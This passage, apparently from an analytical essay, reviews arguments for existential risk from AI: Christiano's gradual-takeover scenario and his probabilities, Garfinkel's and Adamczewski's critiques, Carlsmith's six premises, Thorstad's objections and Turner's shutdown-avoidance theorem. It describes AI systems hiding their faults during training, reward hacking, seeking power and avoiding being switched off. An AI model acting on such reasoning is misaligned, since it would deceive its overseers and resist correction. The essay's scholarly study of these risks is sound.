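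The second answer would violate conservation of expected evidence if both frequent failures and their absence counted as signs of danger. Christiano can avoid that mistake if he accepts that a clear warning would lower the risk by provoking a response. An uneventful period should then raise his estimate of the risk only a little. The size of that increase depends on whether repairs remove bad goals or only teach systems to conceal them, which researchers can test on systems too weak to do serious harm.

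A late repair could also fail because people lack the power, rather than the knowledge, to make it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared widespread use of AI to hiring 100 billion employees and delegating the world's work to them. The collective system would then be much more powerful than the people who did this, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing the change. The comparison does not explain why people would hand over so much before they had good evidence of what the systems would do.

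Christiano has said that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, because an owner who rejects every AI decision they cannot understand gives up much of what AI could do, while a less cautious rival does not. His slow-takeoff argument therefore depends on how governments and markets behave, which Bostrom's argument from an intelligence explosion could mostly ignore. If the main developers could agree to move slowly, or if customers and insurers refused systems that had failed, there would be much more time to learn from mistakes.

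Christiano also writes that the problems he describes are worse when progress is fast, and that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the stereotype, with the same failures happening inside one laboratory. But he is "scared even if we have several years". In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he told his audience that they could remove almost any single factor he was about to describe and still be left with some risk. This implies that foom makes the risk worse but is not an essential premise, although "some risk" is a modest claim.

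### His probabilities

Christiano published a set of estimates in 2023, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces them with their components. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that people build, 7% by later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war |
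| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% additional extinction risk, 15% other ways of going wrong |

More than half of the 46% comes from something other than AI taking control. Christiano warned readers against giving the numbers much weight. Only the 15% had much to do with his own work, and he said the numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another.

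Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, held in 2021, he described the situation as "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. He was nearly certain that everyone would die, so Christiano's comparable estimate is the 11% chance that most people die because of a takeover.

Takeoff speed explains only part of Christiano's position. He wrote that he was not persuaded by arguments that AI takeover is a very strong default, and that he had little sympathy for confidence in either direction about how hard the problem would be. He put the chance that AI systems built by people would take over at about 50%, even if nobody tried to prevent it. He allowed that someone who was sure the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his estimates.

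### The Olympiad forecasts

The 2021 debate also produced a testable forecast. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six difficult problems. That November, Christiano and Yudkowsky gave odds on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in at least one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano recorded the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance of gold and a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

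On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement, which describes two exam sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access and with proofs in ordinary language. There had been some confusion about whether the deadline was the contest or the end of 2025, but Christiano had already clarified, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he meant an AI built before the contest. According to a later comment under his original post, the market resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result.

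Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate because he gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, though both thought it unlikely. Someone who had trusted them equally, and who treated the forecasts as full expressions of their theories, would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano at first recommended updating this way, but withdrew the recommendation because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

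The forecast also had little to do with foom. Christiano explained in advance that his theory concerned crowded and economically important fields, whereas investment in theorem proving had been low and there was almost no trend in AI's Olympiad results to extrapolate. One commenter sided with Yudkowsky for different reasons, and thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability higher than 16%. Yudkowsky had offered other events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and $10 trillion spent on training one model, but they couldn't agree on one that would be settled in time.

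Christiano said that if he lost, a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and social facts than on gradual scaling. It might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He added that gold in only some of the years, without the hardest problems, would move him somewhat less. AI reached the silver standard in 2024 and gold only in the last of the four years, so by his own rule he should have raised his probability of a hard takeoff, though perhaps not by the full 20 points.

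### The tests that discriminate

Disclosure and precedence do little to help distinguish an honest argument from a retreat here, because Christiano had no belief in foom to retreat from. He was already arguing in 2014 that only very fast change would give one AI project a decisive advantage. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (May 2014), he suggested that whoever held resources soon after human-level AI arrived might keep their influence for a very long time. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (August 2014), he forecast that growth would speed up at least tenfold, that wages would fall very low, and that human values would no longer be the only ones shaping the future. He considered the fall in wages the most robust of these predictions, since stopping machines from replacing people would take significant coordination.

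These texts do not predate all criticism of foom, which Robin Hanson had attacked in 2008. They also lack the two mechanisms that make the 2019 essay an argument for catastrophe: repairs that fail as complexity grows and systems that fail together. But they show that Christiano was already concerned about losing influence through ordinary economic competition, and did not invent that concern later to protect a story about foom.

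It is harder to show that Christiano's conclusion follows from his premises. It does follow, without a sudden jump in AI capability, if people become unable to manage without AI before they learn how to check its goals. He shows how that could happen, and his uncertainty about whether AI systems would seek influence fits a 22% probability of AI takeover much better than one of 90%.

Christiano's published numbers are not enough to complete the confidence test. In early 2022 he still gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance. If a hard takeoff led to an AI takeover 73% of the time, it could account for his entire 22% estimate for AI takeover. If takeover were equally likely at either speed, slow scenarios would account for 70% of that estimate. His essays suggest the second reading, but he divides his estimates by what happens to people, not by how fast AI arrives. A separate estimate of the chance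 of AI takeover given a slow takeoff would show how much of his concern remains without a hard one.

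## The 2019–2020 review of the shift by AI safety researchers

Christiano had never relied on the sudden jump, so he could easily leave it out of his argument. Other people in the field had found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments convincing, and around 2019 some of them began to ask publicly whether those arguments were sound. Two of them, Tom Adamczewski and Ben Garfinkel, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Adamczewski credited Garfinkel with many of the ideas in his essay, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

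### Which arguments kept which features

Adamczewski published *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* in May 2019. He had written it by February and released it with what he called significant flaws, because he was starting a new job and did not expect to have time to revise it. He finds three features in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom locates the danger in the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. He assumes a discontinuity, and he concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. The arguments that became prominent later lack at least one of these features:

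| Argument | Is the alignment problem the source? | Does it need a discontinuity? | Is the harm existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Yes, and likely |
| Christiano and Katja Grace: misaligned AI spreads through the economy and human values fade | Yes | No | Apparently left open |
| Misuse of AI, war between great powers, competition that erodes values | No | Not crucially | Rarely |

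The last column bears most directly on the motte-and-bailey charge. As Adamczewski read them, Christiano and Grace took no position on whether the loss of human values would count as an "existential risk". People who drop a premise and also stop short of the gravest conclusion have not kept the old urgency. Christiano was more definite later, when he estimated a 46% chance of an irreversibly ruined future.

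A researcher who posted a summary under the essay explained why the Christiano–Grace argument can do without a jump. One AI must be far ahead of the next most capable AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but AIs only have to be far ahead of people for human values to lose their influence, and this can happen while the AIs remain about equally capable. He also raised the objection that people might correct misaligned systems while they were still weak. He found this objection unsatisfying because an obvious fault can still be hard to fix, and a weak system may be "aligned enough" to be useful, so people would keep using it.

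Another reader agreed that a slower transition makes the problem easier, but asked how slow it would have to be. He was fairly confident that 200 years would be enough, and less confident about shorter periods. He imagined decades of worsening accidents, each followed by a bitter political dispute, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up because they believed smarter systems would help solve the problem.

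Adamczewski also found that proponents had generally made the newer arguments in less detail. This makes the derivation test hard to apply, because readers cannot check whether an unstated step assumes the old premise. For example, arms races count as a newer concern, but a third reader pointed out that governments race partly because they expect whoever gets there first to benefit from sudden progress. A warning about an arms race may therefore depend on many people believing in a jump, even if its author does not. The same reader noted that one of the oldest concerns, whether an AI would keep its values while modifying itself, was unrelated to sudden growth.

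### Whether the jump had been anyone's reason

It was often unclear to Adamczewski which argument actually motivated the people working on AI. He described three attitudes that someone who gives great weight to the distant future might take:

- They work on AI because they think a discontinuity is probable, and would have reason to reconsider if they came to think it improbable.
- They work on AI for reasons that have nothing to do with a discontinuity.
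- They work on AI because a discontinuity is possible, and would continue however improbable it became, because they see no other plausible way to affect the long-term future.

He called these attitudes stylised and expected many people to fall somewhere in between.

One reader thought the review had left out a common view, that a discontinuity is unlikely but still likely enough to prepare for. The priorities of people with this view still depend on the chance of a discontinuity, because they would change them if it fell much further. The reader had the impression that a large portion of those who worried about a discontinuity gave it less than a 50% chance, perhaps much less, but he admitted he did not know the community well enough to say how large.

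If he was right, many people had less to revise than critics suppose. In the invented example used earlier, someone who gave foom a probability of 0.5 and then ruled it out had to lower their estimate of the total risk from 35% to 10%. Someone who had given it only 0.1, with the other numbers unchanged, would go from 15% to 10%. But this defence works only for people whose original claims were equally modest. Someone whose estimate was 15% could not have said that an existential catastrophe was the likely outcome, which is the conclusion Adamczewski finds in *Superintelligence*.

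### Garfinkel's objections

Garfinkel made his doubts public in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He accepted that AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, but questioned what this implied for people's priorities. At the time, about 5% of the grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, the movement's leading grant-maker, went to risks from AI. He discussed the classic arguments at greater length in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

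Garfinkel's general complaint was that the arguments rely on abstract concepts, such as "optimization power" and "general intelligence", and on toy thought experiments. He doubted that these are strong evidence about real machines. He also had a separate objection to each main step.

The first step he questioned was the sudden rise of a single system, which he called the "brain in a box" scenario. AI systems have tended to master human tasks a few at a time, and he thought their generality, independence and planning horizons might also grow smoothly. In that case, the first AI able to do everything a person can do would already be far better than people at most of it, and it would appear in a world full of other very capable systems.

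Gradual progress would help people prepare. Garfinkel compared it to climate change, which governments are handling badly, but which would be much worse if the climate changed overnight. People would also probably see mild forms of any basic safety problem before extreme ones, because fairly important systems would go wrong without destroying the world. Christiano expects these early failures too, but he and Garfinkel disagree about how far the failures would lead people to fix the underlying cause.

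The classic arguments also include the claim that human preferences are too subtle for anyone to write down, so a machine would probably get them wrong. Garfinkel replied that programmers can already use machine learning to train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, even though nobody can write down exactly how to do either. He asked why human preferences should be different. This is a good answer to the phone-number comparison, which depends on designers having to enter every digit themselves. It is a weaker answer to the treacherous turn, because an AI with unfriendly goals would have a reason to behave differently during a test, unlike a system that recognises faces.

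He objected to the style of reasoning behind instrumental convergence, in which someone surveys all the possible designs for a technology, finds that most have some property, and predicts that the real one will have it. Most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, and most possible buildings have giant holes in the floor. Most of the preferences a person could have about the matter in a room would involve tearing everything in it apart, yet people rarely want this. The prediction should depend on whether the process that produces the technology tends to favour benign designs.

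This objection also applies to Christiano's claim that the intended goal is a narrow target, because he infers it from the number of possibilities. It does not apply to his other reason for expecting influence-seeking, which is about what training rewards. Experiments on how training shapes goals could support or undermine that reason.

### Plausible arguments that few people had written up

Garfinkel mostly disagreed with the classic arguments, though they were detailed. He found the newer ones more plausible but not detailed enough to evaluate. He told Lempel and colleagues that many of these amounted to a couple of blog posts from the past year. If the entire case for treating AI as an existential risk had depended on those posts, he would not have been comfortable advocating millions of dollars in funding or large numbers of career changes.

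Garfinkel still supported expanding the field and considered work on AI among the best ways to improve the long-term future. He thought that no cause had an overwhelming case, and that AI safety was neglected and offered at least plausible ways to help. But he wanted the movement to stop signalling that AI was the most important problem by a large margin, and he would not urge people doing other good work to switch. His recommendation was therefore weaker than the one he criticised, although it can look like the suspicious convergence that Lewis describes because it favoured the same field after the premises had changed.

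Part of the trouble was that the arguments for existential risk had too few informed critics. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a response to the talk, argues that nobody qualified was seriously trying to refute them. Prominent machine-learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments obviously misguided and not worth more of their time. An argument that experts dismiss without examining has not been tested, so its supporters may not know which of its steps are weak.

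Some people in the field did test a particular step. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) says he had heard several times that the field had moved on from the idea of one AI exploding in intelligence by itself. He used historical analogies to try to show that one project could still gain a decisive advantage without such a jump. After criticism from Christiano and others, he promised an improved version, but later announced that he had found a big mistake in the original argument and would not write the new version. Few authors are so open about failing to repair an argument, and the episode shows how much could be wrong with one that had seemed good enough to publish.

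*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a later catalogue from AI Impacts, partly answers Adamczewski's request for clarity by setting out separate arguments with counterarguments and naming people who have discussed each one favourably. Bostrom (2014), Christiano (2021) and Yudkowsky (2024) all appear under the entry on capable AI agents whose goals are bad for humans. This suggests considerable continuity across the shift, although someone can discuss an argument favourably without relying on it. Years later, outsiders were still complaining that the AI safety community had no standard argument and no single text to answer, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) do in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote on behalf of Mechanize, a company that critics accuse of endangering the world, so they have an interest in making the case against the company look incoherent.

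### Whether new arguments discredit old ones

In a separate online discussion of a blog post by Philip Trammell, people argued about whether the change was itself evidence against the older arguments. Trammell had asked what to make of the fact that most people who have studied the case for AI risk in depth accept it. In his model, people hear the arguments in rounds, and those unimpressed by one round leave before the next. After a few rounds, most of those left are believers, which can happen even if the claim is false. A reader added that the best-known proponents concentrate too much on one line of argument, such as an intelligence explosion. Someone who leaves early may therefore never have heard the others.

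One participant said that he had studied the main arguments and still doubted them. He also believed that researchers had become more optimistic since *Superintelligence* came out, because more of them now expected continuous progress and because their arguments had shifted. He asked why researchers would change the old arguments if they were sound. He would have expected refinements, but many of the later arguments seemed very new to him.

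A user called ofer replied that a researcher could write about a problem Bostrom did not discuss without giving anyone a reason to think that Bostrom's own arguments are unsound. His example was inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may pursue goals other than the one its training rewarded. The doubter answered that inner alignment refined the old problem of matching an AI's goals to ours by dividing it into two stages. He saw no such connection between Bostrom's scenario and Christiano's "going out with a whimper".

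Each of them was right about his own example. Much of what changed after 2014 was that researchers added problems to the list and left the rest of it as it was. But they had also come to doubt something that was already there. The doubter said that many researchers he had spoken to were suspicious of the idea that one project would leap ahead of the rest of the world. Alice did not defend that idea in the post.

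Daniel Filan suggested that much of the change came from new people writing rather than from the same people changing their minds. The doubter agreed that this made sense, but thought the newcomers would have used the old arguments if they had found them convincing. His inference has some force, because people abandon bad arguments more often than good ones, but how much depends on how often they would have changed the subject anyway. Another participant pointed out that the field now had well-funded organisations with an incentive to make measurable progress, and that this drew researchers towards problems they could already work on, whatever they thought of the other problems.

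A comment under Adamczewski's essay gives a better version of the membership explanation. Some people in 2010 must already have thought that the main danger was bad people using AI, and the group later expanded to include them. Newcomers of this kind had never considered and rejected foom, so their choice of argument is hardly evidence against it, nor is it a retreat from it.

Ofer also doubted that *Superintelligence* relied on a discontinuity. As he remembered the book, Bostrom expects extremely fast progress once AI systems can do everything humans can, which is a different claim. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this kind of progress "continuous, but fast". Ofer's correction does little to support the older argument, because researchers who came to expect a slow takeoff expected neither a discontinuity nor extremely fast progress.

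The doubter cared about speed mainly because gradual progress provides warnings. He thought that for any way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, he could point to a smaller disaster that a weaker system would cause first, and that the smaller disaster would set a precedent for safety. Even with self-improvement, he expected some systems to do it moderately well before others did it very well, so people would see the danger growing. Others were not sure that the world would respond to such warnings by agreeing to stop the research, or that developers in a fast-moving and competitive industry could diagnose a system that was deceiving them.

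### A vague picture filled in later

A forum user named Sammy offered Garfinkel a different defence of the classic arguments. He thought that the claims about rapid progress, orthogonality and instrumental convergence were all correct in the abstract, but that people had applied them too literally. For instance, they had good reason to expect very fast progress at some stage, but assumed that it had to happen suddenly and inside one machine. In his view, the field had begun with a vague philosophical picture and added detail over the following decade, much as a young science does. Since the newer arguments still use the old claims, along with further premises, he thought that the survival of those claims should increase confidence in the basic case.

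Garfinkel accepted that the old and new arguments share a core. He said, roughly, that if people create AI systems more powerful than themselves and with different goals, the result will be bad because nobody will be able to stop them, and that small but important differences in goals may be hard to rule out. Fast progress was a key part of the classic arguments, but he did not count it as part of this core. He was not sure that anyone could turn the core into a rigorous argument.

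He later clarified that the theses about goals are not wrong as people usually state them, but that they fall far short of establishing a high level of risk, and many presentations had treated them as almost sufficient. Sammy's account is fair for those theses, but it may not fit the premise about speed. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson both assumed that growth would become much faster, which some economists would dispute, but they disagreed about how sudden, extreme and local the change would be. If the change is unlikely to be sudden and local, the classic arguments contained a mistaken premise, which adding detail would not correct.

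Sammy's argument about confidence has a further weakness. The common core is a conditional claim followed by a "may", so it is compatible with a risk of 2% or 90%. Its survival is a reason to keep studying the problem, but the higher estimates need support from whatever further premises an author adds. Garfinkel expected that he would still feel there was something to the intuition even if he decided that the newer arguments also had major faults, so his intuition does not depend much on either set of arguments.

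### Changed minds and missing numbers

Garfinkel's testimony shows that the widening of the group cannot fully explain the shift. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer session after the interview, he wrote that many people in the community, including himself, had become more sceptical of the classic arguments over the previous two or three years. He partly credited new or better-formulated criticisms, such as Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, but saw no clear reason why somebody could not have written that essay in the mid-2000s. He felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", but was not sure what.

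Garfinkel's statement meets the disclosure test about as well as a statement can. He named the premise, said that he had once found the arguments convincing, and treated the delay in questioning them as a failure. His account also makes it harder to defend the change as simply a lesson learned from how AI had developed. If the decisive criticism was available years earlier, the people it persuaded could have considered it before they committed money and careers.

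Individuals made these disclosures, mostly to readers who were already interested. Adamczewski's essay drew little discussion when somebody linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader elsewhere guessed that the essay had first circulated privately, and hesitated to comment in case colleagues had already made the same points there. A donor or journalist who had read *Superintelligence* in 2014 could easily have missed the whole review.

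The confidence test needs a probability of catastrophe from before these writers gave up the jump and another from afterwards, and none of them supplied both. One forum contributor described what a consistent response might look like. He thought that whether powerful AI would emerge suddenly was one of the biggest things people's pessimism should depend on, and he hoped that if everyone's probability for it changed by a factor of three, the movement would also change how much of its attention it gave to AI. The researcher who had summarised Adamczewski's essay came closer to giving an estimate. He expected people to cope with misalignment if it arose gradually, mostly because he had a general faith in humanity's ability to deal with problems, and he admitted that he had no specific account of how. He kept working on the problem because AI would have large effects and he thought it worth some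 effort to make them good, a reason that does not require catastrophe to be likely.

The doubter in the other discussion was more pessimistic than he had sounded. When another participant asked whether he still thought the total risk from AI was not very large, he said he regretted using the word "optimism", because he mainly disagreed about whether the traditional sources of risk were compelling. He expected the values of future civilisation to differ from his own in important ways by default, and thought ordinary drift and competition would probably do more damage than technical errors in AI.

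## Carlsmith's argument and Thorstad's challenge to the singularity premise

Garfinkel had found the newer arguments plausible but too brief to evaluate. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a version long enough to criticise step by step. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divides the argument into six premises, gives a probability for each, and multiplies them to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

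Carlsmith says near the start that he focuses less than some writers on extremely rapid progress, on AI that improves itself, or on one actor coming to dominate the world. In a footnote citing Adamczewski and Garfinkel, he agrees that arguments for AI risk have shifted in some places, but writes that for him and various people he knows, the basic idea has stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have reason to disempower people. He disagrees with those who treat a sudden takeoff as essential to this idea.

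### Six premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world, and those models are accurate enough for the systems to understand what they could gain from having power over people.

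| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
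| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises. He also warns that his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

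Most of his technical argument supports the third premise. Like Christiano, he worries about training systems on measurable proxies for what people want. When developers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained on human ratings of how well it grasped an object, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

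Even a perfect measure would not solve the inner alignment problem. Carlsmith imagines an AI trained to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It might learn to look for green arrows instead, and nobody would notice until it entered a maze with the arrow somewhere else.

Carlsmith still gives this premise only 40%, partly because it compares how hard two things are. Nobody will knowingly release an obviously useless system, so the dangerous systems are those that pass their tests. He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people and will design vaccines in exchange for food and entertainment. Scientists could keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory at first, but during a pandemic the pressure to use them would be enormous, and each use would give them more opportunities to take what they wanted. But developers would be watching for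 deception, and he thinks that penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot.

The fourth premise sets a high threshold of $1 trillion in damage, which Carlsmith puts at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expects many smaller failures first, so the premise also requires that people have not responded to them adequately.

In May 2022 he added a note, without giving reasons, that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He left the six original figures in place, so readers cannot see which ones he had reconsidered. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, that APS systems would be possible and that people would have strong incentives to build them, the product of the six estimates would be only 9.9%. Faster progress in AI is therefore unlikely to account for the whole revision, and he had probably also become more pessimistic about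 alignment or about how well people would respond to failures.

### Where speed still matters

Carlsmith lists five features a dramatic takeoff might have, including a discontinuity, an intelligence explosion and one actor getting far ahead. He assumes none of them. He thinks each could make an important difference, but that serious risks can arise without any of them.

Takeoff speed affects Carlsmith's estimate mainly through his fifth premise, the step from very costly failures to the disempowerment of humanity. People might prevent that step through what he calls correction, which includes everything they might do after an AI system starts to misbehave, such as shutting it down, recalling a product, passing laws or agreeing on an international ban. He takes this possibility seriously, pointing out that nuclear accidents led several countries to use less nuclear power and that people have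 mostly refrained from cloning humans. In explaining his 40% for this premise, he writes that, especially if takeoff is slow, it is far from a foregone conclusion that trillion-dollar damage would grow into total disempowerment.

Carlsmith thinks a very rapid rise in AI capabilities is one of the main ways correction could fail. This could happen, for example, if AI increasingly automates its own development. People would then have less time to learn from failures, and a lead of a few months would give an AI, or its owner, a much larger advantage. Such a rise is an intelligence explosion in the broad sense. He does not use it as a premise, but its possibility contributes to the 40%.

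He does not report how much it contributes, and the answer could be a little or nearly all. The following two sets of invented figures both produce his 40%:

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Premise 5 if takeoff is fast | Premise 5 if takeoff is slow | Average | Total risk if a fast takeoff is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 30% | 40% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 10% | 40% | 1.3% |

Giving up a fast takeoff would lower the risk estimate by only about a quarter for someone with the first set of beliefs, but by three-quarters for someone with the second. For the second person, a fast takeoff would be an essential premise even though the written argument never assumes it. These figures probably understate the effect because they hold the other premises fixed, while slower progress would give developers longer to solve the alignment problem.

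Carlsmith explains how correction could fail without a fast takeoff. Like Christiano, he argues that training may teach AI systems to hide their faults, and that competition may lead companies and governments to go ahead despite warnings. He compares this weak response to warnings with the response to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. These are good reasons to doubt that correction will be easy, though they do not establish a figure as precise as 40%.

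### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the premise that Carlsmith leaves out. He considers it an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Progress can also stall at a bottleneck. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which programmers can speed up nine-tenths of the processes but not the rest, so it ends up only ten times faster. The remaining reasons are that physical resources are limited and that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 33-million-fold in fifty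 years, but few would claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also disputes the evidence for Bostrom's growth model, which assumes that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom supports this assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, which he supposes took roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that by 2014 each doubling required about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971, which would mean that hardware was becoming harder to improve.

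These objections are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. In a 2022 draft of the paper, Thorstad conceded that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A shorter burst of progress might still outpace people's efforts to correct problems, which is all that Carlsmith's fast scenarios require. This distinction has become more important since 2026, when AI developers began to claim that AI does a growing share of their research.

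Thorstad became slightly less confident between the two versions. In the draft, he called the hypothesis's growth assumptions "implausible" and said it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. In the published paper, he called the assumptions "undersupported" and added that others may disagree.

Thorstad thinks that casting doubt on the singularity hypothesis weakens the Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument by making it less likely that one AI would leave everyone else behind, and less likely that any AI would have the extraordinary abilities Bostrom describes. He does not claim to have refuted every argument for existential risk from AI. He treats arguments such as Carlsmith's as a separate project and says that, if the singularity hypothesis is improbable, attempts to do without it are in general "to be commended". But he complains that the new arguments have more to prove, and he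 names three difficulties that the old one did not face.

The first is that they must work harder to show that AI could form a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a single agency that makes the highest-level decisions in the world order. If powerful AI emerges slowly, other projects have time to compete and people have time to react. Carlsmith answers that catastrophe does not require a singleton. No single human rules the world, but chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans as a group. He thinks people would be in a precarious position if nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also controlled most scientific and economic growth. That leaves open why so many systems would fail in the same direction.

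Another difficulty is that the abilities on Carlsmith's list, such as hacking and making money, seem too ordinary to support such a large conclusion without much more detail. Thorstad notes a growing consensus that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to destroy humanity would probably fall far short of causing an existential catastrophe.

That comparison is fair against a scenario of pure destruction, but less fair against Carlsmith's scenario, where people may survive and lose control through largely peaceful means, such as AI systems selling useful goods and services. Carlsmith also presents his list partly to illustrate the obstacles such a system would face: chip factories cost billions of dollars, scientific experiments take time, and defences against hacking will improve. Thorstad is right that permanent disempowerment doesn't follow from this list, and Carlsmith's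 40% estimate reflects some of that doubt.

The last difficulty is about urgency. If the danger is far off, today's safety research may be useless by the time it arrives, just as safety methods designed for rule-based AI would be of little use for modern systems. Future generations may also be richer and better informed. But this objection depends on when powerful AI arrives, and a slow takeoff can start soon. The objection is much weaker now than when Thorstad wrote, because developers are building agents with many of the properties on Carlsmith's list.

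### How much power an AI would want

Thorstad gave Carlsmith's argument the separate treatment it needed in another paper. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue power, and separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- *Goal realization.* Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
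- *Goal pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit.* They would be likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that finds power useful might likewise have other goals that stop it from taking power by force. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but that its proponents mostly defend the first.

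Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not a cause for worry. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care so much about something else that this outweighed the harm. He thinks the usual examples of misalignment fall well short of this. In one, an AI that learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys for their own sake. That system was very simple, and he expects systems with broader training to make such mistakes less often.

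Thorstad also tested a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The refusal is evidence against the old worry that a machine would interpret instructions with absurd literalness. It is much weaker evidence about what such a system would do, because an AI with the goal of being released would also have good reason to give that answer. Carlsmith had already written that advanced AI would probably understand what people want, and that the hard part is making it pursue those things for their own sake.

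Thorstad may also ask for more than Carlsmith's argument needs. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns "some" deployed systems, not a wide range of intelligent agents, and his fifth concerns their power-seeking "in aggregate". Many systems could each try to secure a company's profits, a government's survival or their own continued operation, and together leave people with no control, even if none of them wanted to rule the world. Critics can reply that people could more easily bargain with such systems or turn them against one another. But the dispute would then be about how people and institutions would respond, and asking how much power one agent would want could no longer settle it.

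### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem about keeping options open, by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off or go to any one of three rooms, where it must then stay. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes. Switching off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other 18. With 99 rooms, switching off would be best in only one case in 100.

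Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward that the best plan would collect from there. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and E means the average over the rewards the agent might have. For most ways of assigning the rewards, states that offer more options have at least as much power as states that offer fewer. Since an agent that is switched off has only one option, most reward assignments favour avoiding being switched off.

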